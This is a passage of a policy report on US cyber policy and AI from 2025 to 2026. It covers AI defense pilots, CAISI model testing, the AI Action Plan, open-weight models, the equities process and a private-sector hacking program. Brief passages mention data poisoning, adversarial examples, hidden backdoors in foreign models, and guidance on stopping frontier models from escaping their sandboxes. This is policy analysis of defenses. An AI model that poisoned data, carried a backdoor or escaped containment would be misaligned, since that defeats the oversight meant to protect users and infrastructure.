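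The micromanagement argument against the pilots is that the Energy and Defense Departments know best whether AI is worth a trial and don't need a president to order one. Trump's order didn't forbid them to hold one. CISA's 2024 finding that AI detection tools sometimes brought negligible improvement also gave some support for caution.

### Whether the cuts weakened defense

Trump's critics mostly attacked other parts of the order. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy told CyberScoop that the administration couldn't say it cared about cybersecurity while rolling back an "incredible accountability control". He meant Biden's requirement that companies selling software to the government certify to CISA that they had developed it securely. CISA would have checked a sample of the certificates, and the National Cyber Director would have published the results and named the companies.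 Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies objected to the loss of digital identity measures, according to *Trump administration takes aim at Biden and Obama cybersecurity rules*.

Williams's complaint is indirectly relevant to AI. If the check led suppliers to remove more flaws before sale, losing it may affect the balance between attackers and defenders more than losing a pilot would. The White House doubted that certificates lead to better code.

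The Congressional Research Service came closest to saying that cutting the AI programs weakened defense. It suggested that Congress examine how well the private sector could act "without federal direction and resources", and how reductions in agency programs would affect defense against hostile states. It also noted that the president's budget for 2026 generally reduced cybersecurity funding at agencies. Those reductions weaken the administration's reply, because an agency with less money is less able to start a pilot on its own.

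The cuts ended little or no work already under way, which counts against the critics. The Congressional Research Service reported that many of the efforts in Executive Order 14144 had never started, because Biden signed it so late in his term. When Trump amended the order, the first deadline in its AI section was still nine days away. Defenders lost programs they might have had, but it is hard to judge how much the Defense Department program would have helped them, because the order's instruction to the department was only one sentence long.

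The energy pilot is the more serious loss. Trump cancelled it two months before DARPA's final, without knowing how well the finalists' systems would work. At least one of the teams later had trouble finding infrastructure companies willing to use its system, a problem the federal trial with energy companies was meant to address. The pilot's assessment could also have shown whether automatic patching is safe on equipment that has to keep running, which DARPA's contest didn't test. Individual companies have less reason to pay for such a trial when most of the benefit goes to others in the industry. The same is true of labeled datasets, since a company that builds one bears the whole cost and may prefer to keep it to itself.

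The cuts also affected research on the security of AI and its output. Biden's second research topic was the security of AI-written code, which companies now use far more widely. If AI assistants introduce flaws faster than other AI tools remove them, defenders lose ground even when every tool works as intended. Agencies could still fund that research after June 2025, but they no longer had an order to prioritize it.

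### What became of the memorandum and its tests

The October 2024 memorandum used definitions from Executive Order 14110 but remained in force after that order was rescinded. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance.

The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's memorandum "outdated" and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers. Biden had asked for purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems", though the military could have become dependent anyway. None of these complaints was about testing models' cyber abilities.

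Unclassified testing continued under Trump. Biden had made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute became CAISI in June 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes its role in almost the same words but attributes that role to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. By May 5, 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, compared with the two Biden had asked for. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which gives evaluators a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The TRAINS task force also survived and had grown to more than ten agencies.

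It is harder to tell what became of the NSA's classified tests. The new memorandum doesn't repeat Biden's instruction to measure how far AI could speed up attacks. The White House instead gave the agency related work, starting with 120 days to help develop partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology from theft. These partnerships could include joint red-team exercises. The NSA also had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, which are meant to show whether the government can rely on a system, not whether a hacker could use it.

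Trump had already addressed hackers in an order three days earlier. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and lets the NSA's director decide which models pass the threshold. Classified testing thus remained federal policy, but its results would now be used to apply a threshold, which Biden's memorandum hadn't set.

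The NSA center that Biden put in charge of the classified cyber tests has since changed its name, and the agency's website now lists it as the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The page describes protecting AI systems from attack and doesn't mention testing their hacking ability. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't say whether any developer had yet given it an unreleased model.

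## America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

Nearly seven weeks after cutting Biden's programs for AI in cyber defense, the Trump administration gave its own view of what AI would do for attackers and defenders in a few paragraphs of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is mostly about winning a race for "global dominance" in AI. Trump had ordered it in January, and it was signed by his advisers Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency), and Marco Rubio (national security). Its measures are "recommended policy actions", so it has less force than an executive order. The sections on cybersecurity contain no deadlines or funding amounts.

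### The argument about infrastructure owners

The main passage is headed "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". Its reasoning has four steps:

1. As AI systems get better at writing software, they become more useful for both attack and defense.
2. Strong defenses are especially important for owners of critical infrastructure, many of whom have little money.
3. AI systems can be "excellent defensive tools".
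4. So "with continued adoption" of these tools, the owners "can stay ahead of emerging threats".

America's AI Action Plan takes a clearer position than most earlier documents did. Its position is that AI helps both attackers and defenders, and that defenders benefit more if they adopt it. The White House gave no dates and left out Treasury's 2024 warning that attackers would probably benefit first.

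The first step is the least doubtful. For example, attackers and defenders can both use the systems DARPA released. But the two uses may not expand equally, and the conclusion depends on how they compare. If AI made attackers ten times as productive and the owners who adopted it twice as productive, the owners would fall behind even though the first three steps were true.

The evidence for the third step was mixed when the plan came out. CISA's pilot had found little benefit in some cases, but DARPA's final gave stronger evidence a month later. In August 2026 more than 100 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, backed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which said that AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses". Many of these organizations sell AI or security products, so they have a commercial interest in this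 view.

The signatories were less optimistic about timing, seeing only "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more common and sophisticated. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* notes that this is the signatories' own assessment, not an independent finding.

The fourth step is the weakest because "continued adoption" implies that owners are already adopting AI. Thirteen pages earlier, the White House complained of "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organizations. It named health care among several critical sectors that were particularly slow, and blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. Both statements could be true, since a large bank may have used machine learning for years while a rural hospital has barely started, but the second step is about owners like the hospital.

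The phrase "stay ahead" is doubtful for a similar reason. Owners weren't clearly ahead to begin with. Verizon's patching figures and Mandiant's exploitation figures both suggest that many were behind.

### What a small utility could do with the tools

A town water utility might have two computer technicians and no security specialist. If it bought its control software from a manufacturer and doesn't have the source code, it can make little direct use of a system that searches source code for flaws. The manufacturer can run such a system, but the utility then has another patch to install.

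The utility itself could use an AI tool to list its machines, identify which ones are exposed to the internet and rank the problems it finds. If the tool finds 30 problems and each takes four hours to fix and test, one technician would need 120 hours, or three weeks, to fix them all. A good ranking helps the technician choose what to fix first, but someone still has to do the other repairs and decide when the town can do without a pump.

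In September 2026, it was still unclear whether AI helps defenders as small as local governments. That month the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, announced a pilot in which state and local governments would use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which risks to reduce first. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), the pilot aims to determine whether AI can help them make better decisions and respond faster. Many local governments report having fewer than five dedicated security employees. They have also been more responsible for their own defense since federal support changed for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which they exchange warnings.

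But a small owner may not need to run the AI itself. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* announced more than 35 products and services from partners that use OpenAI's cyber models. The partners operate some of these for the customer. A utility could hire such a service, or get AI through an update to a security product it already has. This is probably the most realistic way for the White House's condition to be met.

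The information technology industry's sharing center, IT-ISAC, warned in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that AI may make some security functions cheaper while raising costs elsewhere. OpenAI and the other signatories of the open letter asked governments to fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget, and to give water utilities and hospitals hands-on support.

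The plan's cybersecurity sections offer neither. Other sections recommend test sites for AI tools and NIST-led efforts to speed up adoption in fields such as health care and energy. These measures could reduce distrust and confusion about standards, but they do not give the utility a third technician. Trump had also just cancelled the energy pilot.

### What the White House recommended

Right after arguing for adoption, the White House warned that AI tools can themselves become targets, and gave two examples. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In an adversarial example attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model makes an error, for instance by changing a malicious file until a detector classifies it as harmless. Most of the recommended measures address such dangers.

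| Measure | Who leads | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| An AI information-sharing center | Homeland Security | Threats to AI and, probably, threats from attackers who use it |
| Guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | Mostly weaknesses in AI systems |
| Sharing of AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies with companies | No single agency | Weaknesses in AI systems |
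| Updated frameworks for responsible and generative AI | Defense Department | The military's own AI |
| A standard for AI assurance | Director of National Intelligence | The intelligence agencies' own AI |
| Standards and equipment for incident response teams | NIST | Incidents involving AI |
| Revised CISA response playbooks | No agency named | Incidents involving AI |
| Encouragement to share information on AI flaws, under Executive Order 14306 | Defense, Homeland Security and intelligence officials | Weaknesses in AI systems |
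| Evaluation of frontier models | CAISI | Models that could help attackers, among other risks |

Of these measures, only the last and probably the first deal with attackers who use AI. None of them provides defenders with AI tools, although the whole argument depends on defenders adopting such tools.

"Secure by design" also has a narrower meaning in the plan than in CISA's roadmap. CISA wanted every software maker to remove flaws before selling its products. The White House wrote that all AI in safety-critical uses should be secure by design, but the two actions it recommended under that heading concern only AI that the military and intelligence agencies use.

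A conventional security team might misread a failure in an AI system. If an AI program at the water utility shuts off a pump, an intruder may have tampered with it, or the program may have made a mistake. For incident response, the White House therefore wanted CISA's playbooks, which tell agencies how to handle incidents and vulnerabilities, to require security chiefs to consult AI and privacy officials and CAISI. It also suggested that response teams have "fly-away kits", portable equipment they can take to the site.

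The R Street Institute, in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the plan's recognition that cybersecurity, innovation and construction are complementary. That seems a fair description of the text, though it doesn't settle who pays for the security.

The White House justified the evaluations by arguing that, because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Earlier documents hadn't stated this reason so directly. CAISI was to test the models together with their developers and examine foreign models for hidden backdoors. Because of CAISI's evaluations, this measure has the clearest record of being carried out.

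### Support for open-weight models

A preview of a danger is useful only if it leaves time to prepare, and the plan's policy on open-weight models could remove that time.

The White House wanted the government to create "a supportive environment" for open models, though it left developers to decide whether to release them. It argued that these models free startups from dependence on a single supplier, that academic researchers need them, and that businesses and governments can use them with data they can't send to an outside company. It also said they have "geostrategic value" because American open models could become the standard in business and research around the world. It recommended easier access to computing power for startups and academics, and asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt the models.

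In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights but wanted the government to monitor them. The 2025 plan's section on open models doesn't mention monitoring or misuse.

The point about sensitive data is strong in cybersecurity, because an intruder would want a list of a utility's unpatched machines. Security companies can also adapt open models and sell the result to customers who couldn't build it themselves. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched an Open Secure AI Alliance to build an "open defense stack for agents", though some big names were missing from it, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. An American restriction couldn't have stopped the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

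The main objection is that attackers can use the same models without safeguards or supervision, which particularly undermines the preview argument. CAISI's tests of a closed American model may show what adversaries will have months later, but if the developer publishes the weights, adversaries can have the model the same day.

Releasing a model to both sides at once also favors attackers, because they can act on what it finds sooner than defenders can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on day 0 a developer releases the weights of a model that can find a certain flaw. Attackers have an exploit by day 2. The software's maker releases a patch on day 10, and owners take another 30 days to install it, so they are exposed from day 2 to day 40. If the maker had received the model 60 days before everyone else, the patch would have come out on day −50 and owners would have installed it by day −20.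 Attackers could have studied the patch before owners installed it, but without the model's help.

America's AI Action Plan didn't recommend a head start of this kind for open-weight models, or say what should happen if CAISI found, before an open release, that a model was very good at writing exploits. The release might still pass NTIA's test of marginal risk, but that has to be judged one model at a time, and the plan included no test of its own.

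### The missing information-sharing center

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, collects reports of attacks and flaws from organizations in one sector, such as water, finance or health care, and passes warnings among them. The proposed AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies could use it to report threats such as autonomous malware or flaws in their models, and federal agencies could use it to alert infrastructure owners quickly. A small utility benefits by learning from attacks on other organizations without paying for its own research.

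The IT-ISAC argued that the government didn't need a new center. It said that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no separate center. It also said that existing centers already discuss AI threats, and that the government can already give them more information. The IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this work, but its argument has some force. Six months before the plan, CISA (2025) had also published its playbook for sharing information about AI threats.

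A flaw in a widely used AI model can affect banks and hospitals at the same time, but AI isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the government recognizes. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make it one and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead.

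In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said the proposal was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were considering several options and wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. Homeland Security doesn't appear to have launched the center by early December 2026. The administration launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 under a later executive order, but it has the narrower purpose of sharing vulnerabilities that AI has found, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

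In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argued that the lack of regular channels caused problems in the meantime. She described the June 2026 dispute between the government and Anthropic over access to Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking ability, as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. She partly blamed obstacles to sharing information. She also wrote that channels for cyber threats are better developed than those for biological ones, so companies may still have someone to contact without an AI-ISAC.

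An industry source told Axios that staff cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

The lack of legal protection is another obstacle. The administration scrapped the council through which infrastructure companies and the government had consulted each other, and in July 2026 Homeland Security introduced a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. The old council protected participants from liability for what they discussed, but the new charter doesn't, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A company that fears an antitrust case or a regulator's attention has a reason not to disclose an intrusion, and might withhold that information from an AI-ISAC that lacked such protection.

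### New guidance and NIST's profile

Federal agencies have made more progress on AI security guidance than on the center. On October 16, 2026, agencies led by CISA and the NSA urged frontier AI developers to strengthen their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they test models, and to stop models from escaping. They also recommended independent testing. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls this the government's most detailed guidance so far, though it is voluntary. The guidance covers only part of what the plan requested, because a utility that buys an AI product doesn't run the developer's tests.

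A document that NIST is preparing would be more useful to the utility. The plan's cybersecurity sections don't mention it, but it covers much of the same ground. The preliminary draft, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, came out on December 16, 2025. A profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which organizations use to manage their security risks, to a particular subject. NIST divided this one into three overlapping areas, and the water utility again supplies hypothetical examples:

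- **Secure** is about protecting AI systems, such as keeping false readings out of a program that looks for leaks.
- **Defend** is about using AI for security, perhaps to notice an unusual login to the pump controls.
- **Thwart** is about resisting attacks that use AI, for example by preparing staff for convincing fraudulent emails and installing patches sooner.

NIST's categories are better suited to comparing offense and defense than those in Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners, because they cover AI's help to defenders as well as its dangers. The Homeland Security guidelines had no category for benefits.

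The division also shows a difference between attackers and defenders that the White House's argument omits. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, notes that some organizations may not use AI yet. The utility can avoid most of the work under "Secure" by not buying AI, and it can do without "Defend", but it can't opt out of "Thwart" because attackers will decide whether to use AI against it.

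NIST took comments until January 30, 2026, and held a workshop that month. Participants raised the profile's stability over time and the need for practical examples and consistent terms for AI, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May.

The terms have since become less consistent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". NIST's page now uses "Cyber SI Profile" and "Generative SI", but the draft it links to still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

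In mid-November 2026, NIST still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq wrote in *Cyber AI Profiles* that a full public draft would follow the preliminary one, so NIST has at least one more draft to publish before the final version.

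## The March 2026 Cyber Strategy and the government's own use of AI for attack

Most federal documents before 2026 treated cyber attackers as outsiders, such as criminals, foreign states or customers who misuse a model. But the American government also breaks into other people's computers, and *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House released on March 6, put that at the front of its policy. A government that both attacks and defends can gain from AI in either role, which complicates its statements about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

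### What the White House promised

The strategy has six pillars. Under the first, on shaping adversaries' behavior, the White House promised to deploy "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" and to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". The others cover lighter regulation, modernizing federal networks, securing critical infrastructure, staying ahead in emerging technologies, and training a workforce. The promises about AI are scattered among them:

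| Where | Promise | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pillars | Outcompete rivals who sell "low cost" AI with built-in censorship, surveillance and bias | Trade and influence |
| Pillar 3, federal networks | Adopt AI security products to defend federal networks and deter intrusions at scale | Defense |
| Pillar 5, emerging technologies | Secure data centers, data and models, and promote innovation in AI security | Protecting AI itself |
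| Pillar 5 | Swiftly implement AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" threat actors | Defense |
| Pillar 5 | Rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI that can "securely scale network defense and disruption" | Defense and probably attack |
| Pillar 5 | Use diplomacy to ensure that generative and agentic AI advance innovation and stability | Diplomacy |
| Pillar 5 | Expose and hinder foreign AI platforms that censor, surveil and mislead their users | Trade and influence |

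The strategy links AI to attack only in its sentence on agentic AI, which carries out tasks with many steps under little supervision. The link depends on the word "disruption", which could mean removing an intruder from one's own network. But elsewhere in the strategy the White House used "disrupt" for adversaries' networks and campaigns, so it probably also had American operations abroad in mind.

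None of the six pillars mentions hackers who use AI. The White House worried instead about foreign AI that censors or spies on its users. Leaving out these hackers is odd, because the administration had written only eight months earlier, in America's AI Action Plan, that AI was becoming more useful for both attack and defense. The strategy treats AI as helping American defenders, and probably American attackers, if the government adopts it quickly.

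The White House set no deadline or budget for what it promised to do "swiftly" and "rapidly". Nine months earlier, Trump had cancelled the Defense Department program to use advanced AI for cyber defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump rescinded some of Biden's efforts toward the same outcomes, and that it is not yet clear whether his own will replace them.

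### Biden's strategy of 2023

At five pages of text, the 2026 strategy is the shortest American cyber strategy in a decade, according to Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America*. Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 ran to more than 30 pages and divided its five pillars into 27 objectives. Four months later, his administration published an implementation plan that gave agencies tasks and dates. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that Trump's strategy would also come with an action plan, but five days after the release the Congressional Research Service could not find one.

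Biden's strategy was much longer than the 2026 strategy but mentioned AI only in passing, probably in part because it came out about three months after ChatGPT. It warned that AI systems can surprise even their creators and were adding complexity and risk to important technology, and it included AI among the priorities for federal security research. It took no position on whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The 2026 strategy says more about AI, though mostly as a list of intentions.

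Trump's 2026 strategy and Biden's 2023 strategy are closer on offense than their tone suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that disrupting malicious actors' networks was already a priority in 2023. The strategies differ more on software makers' liability. Biden had called for making software makers liable for insecure products, and *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2025) urged Trump to take up the proposal, but Trump's strategy does not include it. The White House did promise to "address liability", but in a sentence about reducing the burden of compliance, so it more likely meant limiting companies' liability than extending it.

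That choice matters for the offense-defense balance because liability would give software makers a financial reason to use AI to remove flaws before selling their products. The 2026 strategy relies more on stopping attackers.

### Why a government that attacks has a mixed interest

The Defense Department generally calls a cyber operation "offensive" if it takes place outside the networks that the government and its partners protect, even if its purpose is mainly defensive, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). Deleting stolen passwords from a criminal's server abroad would count, as would disabling an enemy's radar.

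Both kinds of operation may need a way into someone else's computer, and an unpatched flaw often provides one. Suppose an NSA analyst uses a model to find a zero-day in the software of a router that both American power companies and a foreign army use. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the patch will protect both. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can spy on the army, but the power companies remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

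The government makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) explains that the process determines when and how agencies disclose unknown flaws to the companies concerned, or withhold them for government purposes. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests in a flaw.

According to *On VEP*, the public first learned of the process in 2014 from an Obama administration blog post about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that the NSA had apparently not known about. More details emerged after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. In November 2017 the first Trump administration released the process's charter. In *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) welcomed the release as a reversal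 of the earlier secrecy.

Under the charter, an agency that discovers a flaw not publicly known submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretary, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The other agencies have a few working days to say whether they have an interest in it. Their experts try to agree, and if they can't, a board of agency representatives decides. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it would be for intelligence or military operations. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the case a year later.

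The government does disclose some flaws. In January 2020, the NSA announced that it had reported a critical one in Windows 10 to Microsoft. Attackers could have used it to read encrypted web traffic and pass off malware as legitimate code, according to *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021). But outsiders can't check decisions to keep a flaw secret, and Kenway and Garcia criticize the process for lacking accountability and transparency.

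### When AI finds flaws by the hundred

Officials designed the process for flaws that experts found slowly and at great expense. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first discovery of an unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reported AI discoveries numbered in the single or double digits, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of flaws from all sources doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws AI found let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, which is one of the most useful things a flaw can let a spy agency do.

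The workload is a problem. In a hypothetical case where ten agencies each spent two hours on a flaw, a batch of 500 would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Officials could sort flaws automatically and review only the serious ones, but half of a batch found by AI may still need review.

Rediscovery is probably the more serious problem. Keeping a flaw is relatively safe only while nobody else knows about it, and AI gives many more people the means to find it. Suppose, again using invented rates, that the chance of someone else finding a given flaw is 2 percent a month. The chance over a year is then about 21 percent. At 15 percent a month, it is 86 percent, and a board that reviews flaws yearly would usually reconsider a flaw after someone else had found it. A review period that was tolerable in 2017 may therefore be too long now.

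When flaws are abundant, an agency also loses less by disclosing one, because it can soon find another way into the same system. The balance of interests should therefore shift toward telling the maker. But the agency could disclose 400 of 500 flaws and still keep more than it ever had before. Disclosing hundreds at once could also overwhelm volunteer maintainers, who already struggled with the reports from DARPA's finalists.

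Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argued in September that the coming surge in AI-found flaws "demands changes" to the process. Daniel wrote the 2014 blog post when he was Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Some of the older reform proposals would suit the new conditions. War Room, an online journal of the Army War College, lists shorter retention, more frequent reassessment and a seat for the private sector among them. The government doesn't appear to have publicly revised the charter to deal with flaws found in bulk.

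The process also covers only flaws that agencies submit to it. A company that finds the same flaw with its own model can report it to the vendor without asking the NSA. As more companies do so, the government loses some of its power to decide whether a flaw stays secret.

### What is public about AI in American operations

Very little is public about how the military or the intelligence agencies use AI to attack. In the strategy, the White House boasted of cyber operators' part in the strike on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but it didn't say whether they had used AI. It was more direct about AI when it promised to scale "disruption" with AI agents, but that was a plan for future operations.

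Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, requested about $5 million for a new AI project in fiscal 2026, out of roughly $1.3 billion for research and development. That suggests a small start, but it is a poor guide to total spending because classified programs may fund more and a model bought for general use can also write exploits. The NSA's wish for "access to all the models" is also hard to interpret, because the agency could use them for testing, defense or attack.

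### Companies as the government's hackers

In the strategy's most disputed sentence, the government promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* that this sounded like permission for companies to attack hackers, which he called "an incredibly dumb idea".

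Officials denied that they wanted companies to conduct cyber offense. In March, Cairncross said he wasn't talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. He wanted them to share what they saw so that the government could respond. Defense One (2026) reported that executives and officials had spent a year discussing a bolder approach, modeled on the letters of marque that once licensed private ships to attack enemies.

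On August 12, Trump nevertheless ordered a program that lets companies hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf. The White House's *EXPANDING CAPABILITIES TO COMBAT TRANSNATIONAL CYBER-ENABLED CRIME* (2026) assigns the program to the National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement body, under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. Companies can secretly break into criminals' systems to collect information, and can manipulate, disrupt or destroy those systems.

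In March the Congressional Research Service had listed questions that any such scheme would have to answer. Trump's memorandum answers some of them:

| Question in March | Answer in August |
|---|---|
| Will the government vet companies? | Yes, for skill, past performance, reliability, staff and the security of their premises |
| Who approves targets? | Companies propose operations, and the directors must coordinate and approve each one in writing |
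| What may companies do? | Spy on, disrupt or destroy systems, but the directors can't approve operations likely to kill, seriously injure or amount to a use of force |
| What protects them from liability? | They act under the government's legal authority, but the memorandum grants no explicit immunity |
| What about insurance? | Not mentioned, though the departments can demand a bond of at least $1 million, forfeited for breach of contract |
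| What are the risks to companies and the country? | Companies must stop and report if they hit an American target by mistake; the memorandum doesn't assess retaliation |

This is much more restrictive than letting companies strike back on their own, which answers part of Schneier's objection. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, calls the plan "surprisingly measured" and says it addresses a real problem. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), American consumers reported more than $20.8 billion in losses from that problem for 2025.

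The definition of a target is weaker than the approval procedure. Companies may not attack part of a foreign government, but officials will assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" establishes otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that groups treated as independent can include criminals who receive state support. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that criminal hackers in Russia are difficult to distinguish from the government. An American company might therefore provoke a foreign government by attacking a group it believes to be an independent criminal gang.

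Companies may also sign commercial agreements with the victims and agencies that supply them with threat information. A company that earns money from operations has a reason to propose more of them, so how the government pays matters a good deal. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warned that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that payment and protections for companies were still unresolved in mid-October, when the administration was moving to staff the program's leadership. The directors' operating procedures were due on October 11, and their first report is due by February 8, 2027.

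The memorandum doesn't mention AI. It directs the center to use automation to streamline the program where appropriate, and its published text doesn't forbid companies from using AI in an operation. If AI lets companies find targets and draft proposals much faster, the written approvals could become a bottleneck like the one in the equities process. Officials would then have to slow the companies down or review each proposal less carefully.

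In September, Cairncross defended the program, arguing that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). His position in March had been narrower, although in both months he kept the government in charge. By November he was leaving the government after clashes with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*).

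### Whether offense protects the defender

The case for offense is that the United States has absorbed the harm from attacks for too long and should impose consequences on the attackers instead. Cairncross made this argument in his first major speech in office, in September 2025, according to ITIF's *National Cyber Director Cairncross Is Right to Emphasize Preemptive Cyber Defense* (2025). Besides hacking back, sanctions, arrests and seized money can make an attack unprofitable. "We don't have to cyber them because they've cybered us," an official named Lind told Europeans who asked about the policy, The Record reported.

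In the simplest version of the argument, a criminal attacks if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the attack plus the expected penalty. In this invented example, the prize is $100,000, and if there is a penalty, the criminal has an 8 percent chance of losing $200,000.

| Case | Expected gain | Cost of attack | Expected penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20% of $100,000 = $20,000 | $5,000 | none | +$15,000 |
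| The government imposes penalties | $20,000 | $5,000 | $16,000 | −$1,000 |
| AI then makes attacks cheaper | $20,000 | $500 | $16,000 | +$3,500 |
| Owners also patch, so 5% of attacks succeed | $5,000 | $500 | $16,000 | −$11,500 |
| Owners patch, but there is no penalty | $5,000 | $500 | none | +$4,500 |

Penalties can deter an attack that would still be profitable with patching alone, which supports the administration's position. But AI can cancel the effect of a penalty by making attacks cheaper, so the government would have to keep raising the penalty as the tools improved. Patching, by contrast, cuts the share of successful attacks from 20 to 5 percent even if nobody is deterred.

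Deterrence assumes that the government can identify attackers and reach something they value. This is harder if AI lets many unskilled people attack, since there are more of them to find and each has less to lose. Disabling a gang's servers disrupts its attacks even if it isn't deterred, but the gang can rebuild, perhaps with AI's help.

Foreign states may also respond to penalties by attacking more. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that countries unable to match American military power have strong incentives to retaliate in cyberspace, and that the strategy doesn't deal with this. The Council notes that Iranian state-aligned hackers have reportedly broken into American critical infrastructure since the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Such retaliation would harm the owners of power grids and banks, who had no say in the original operation.

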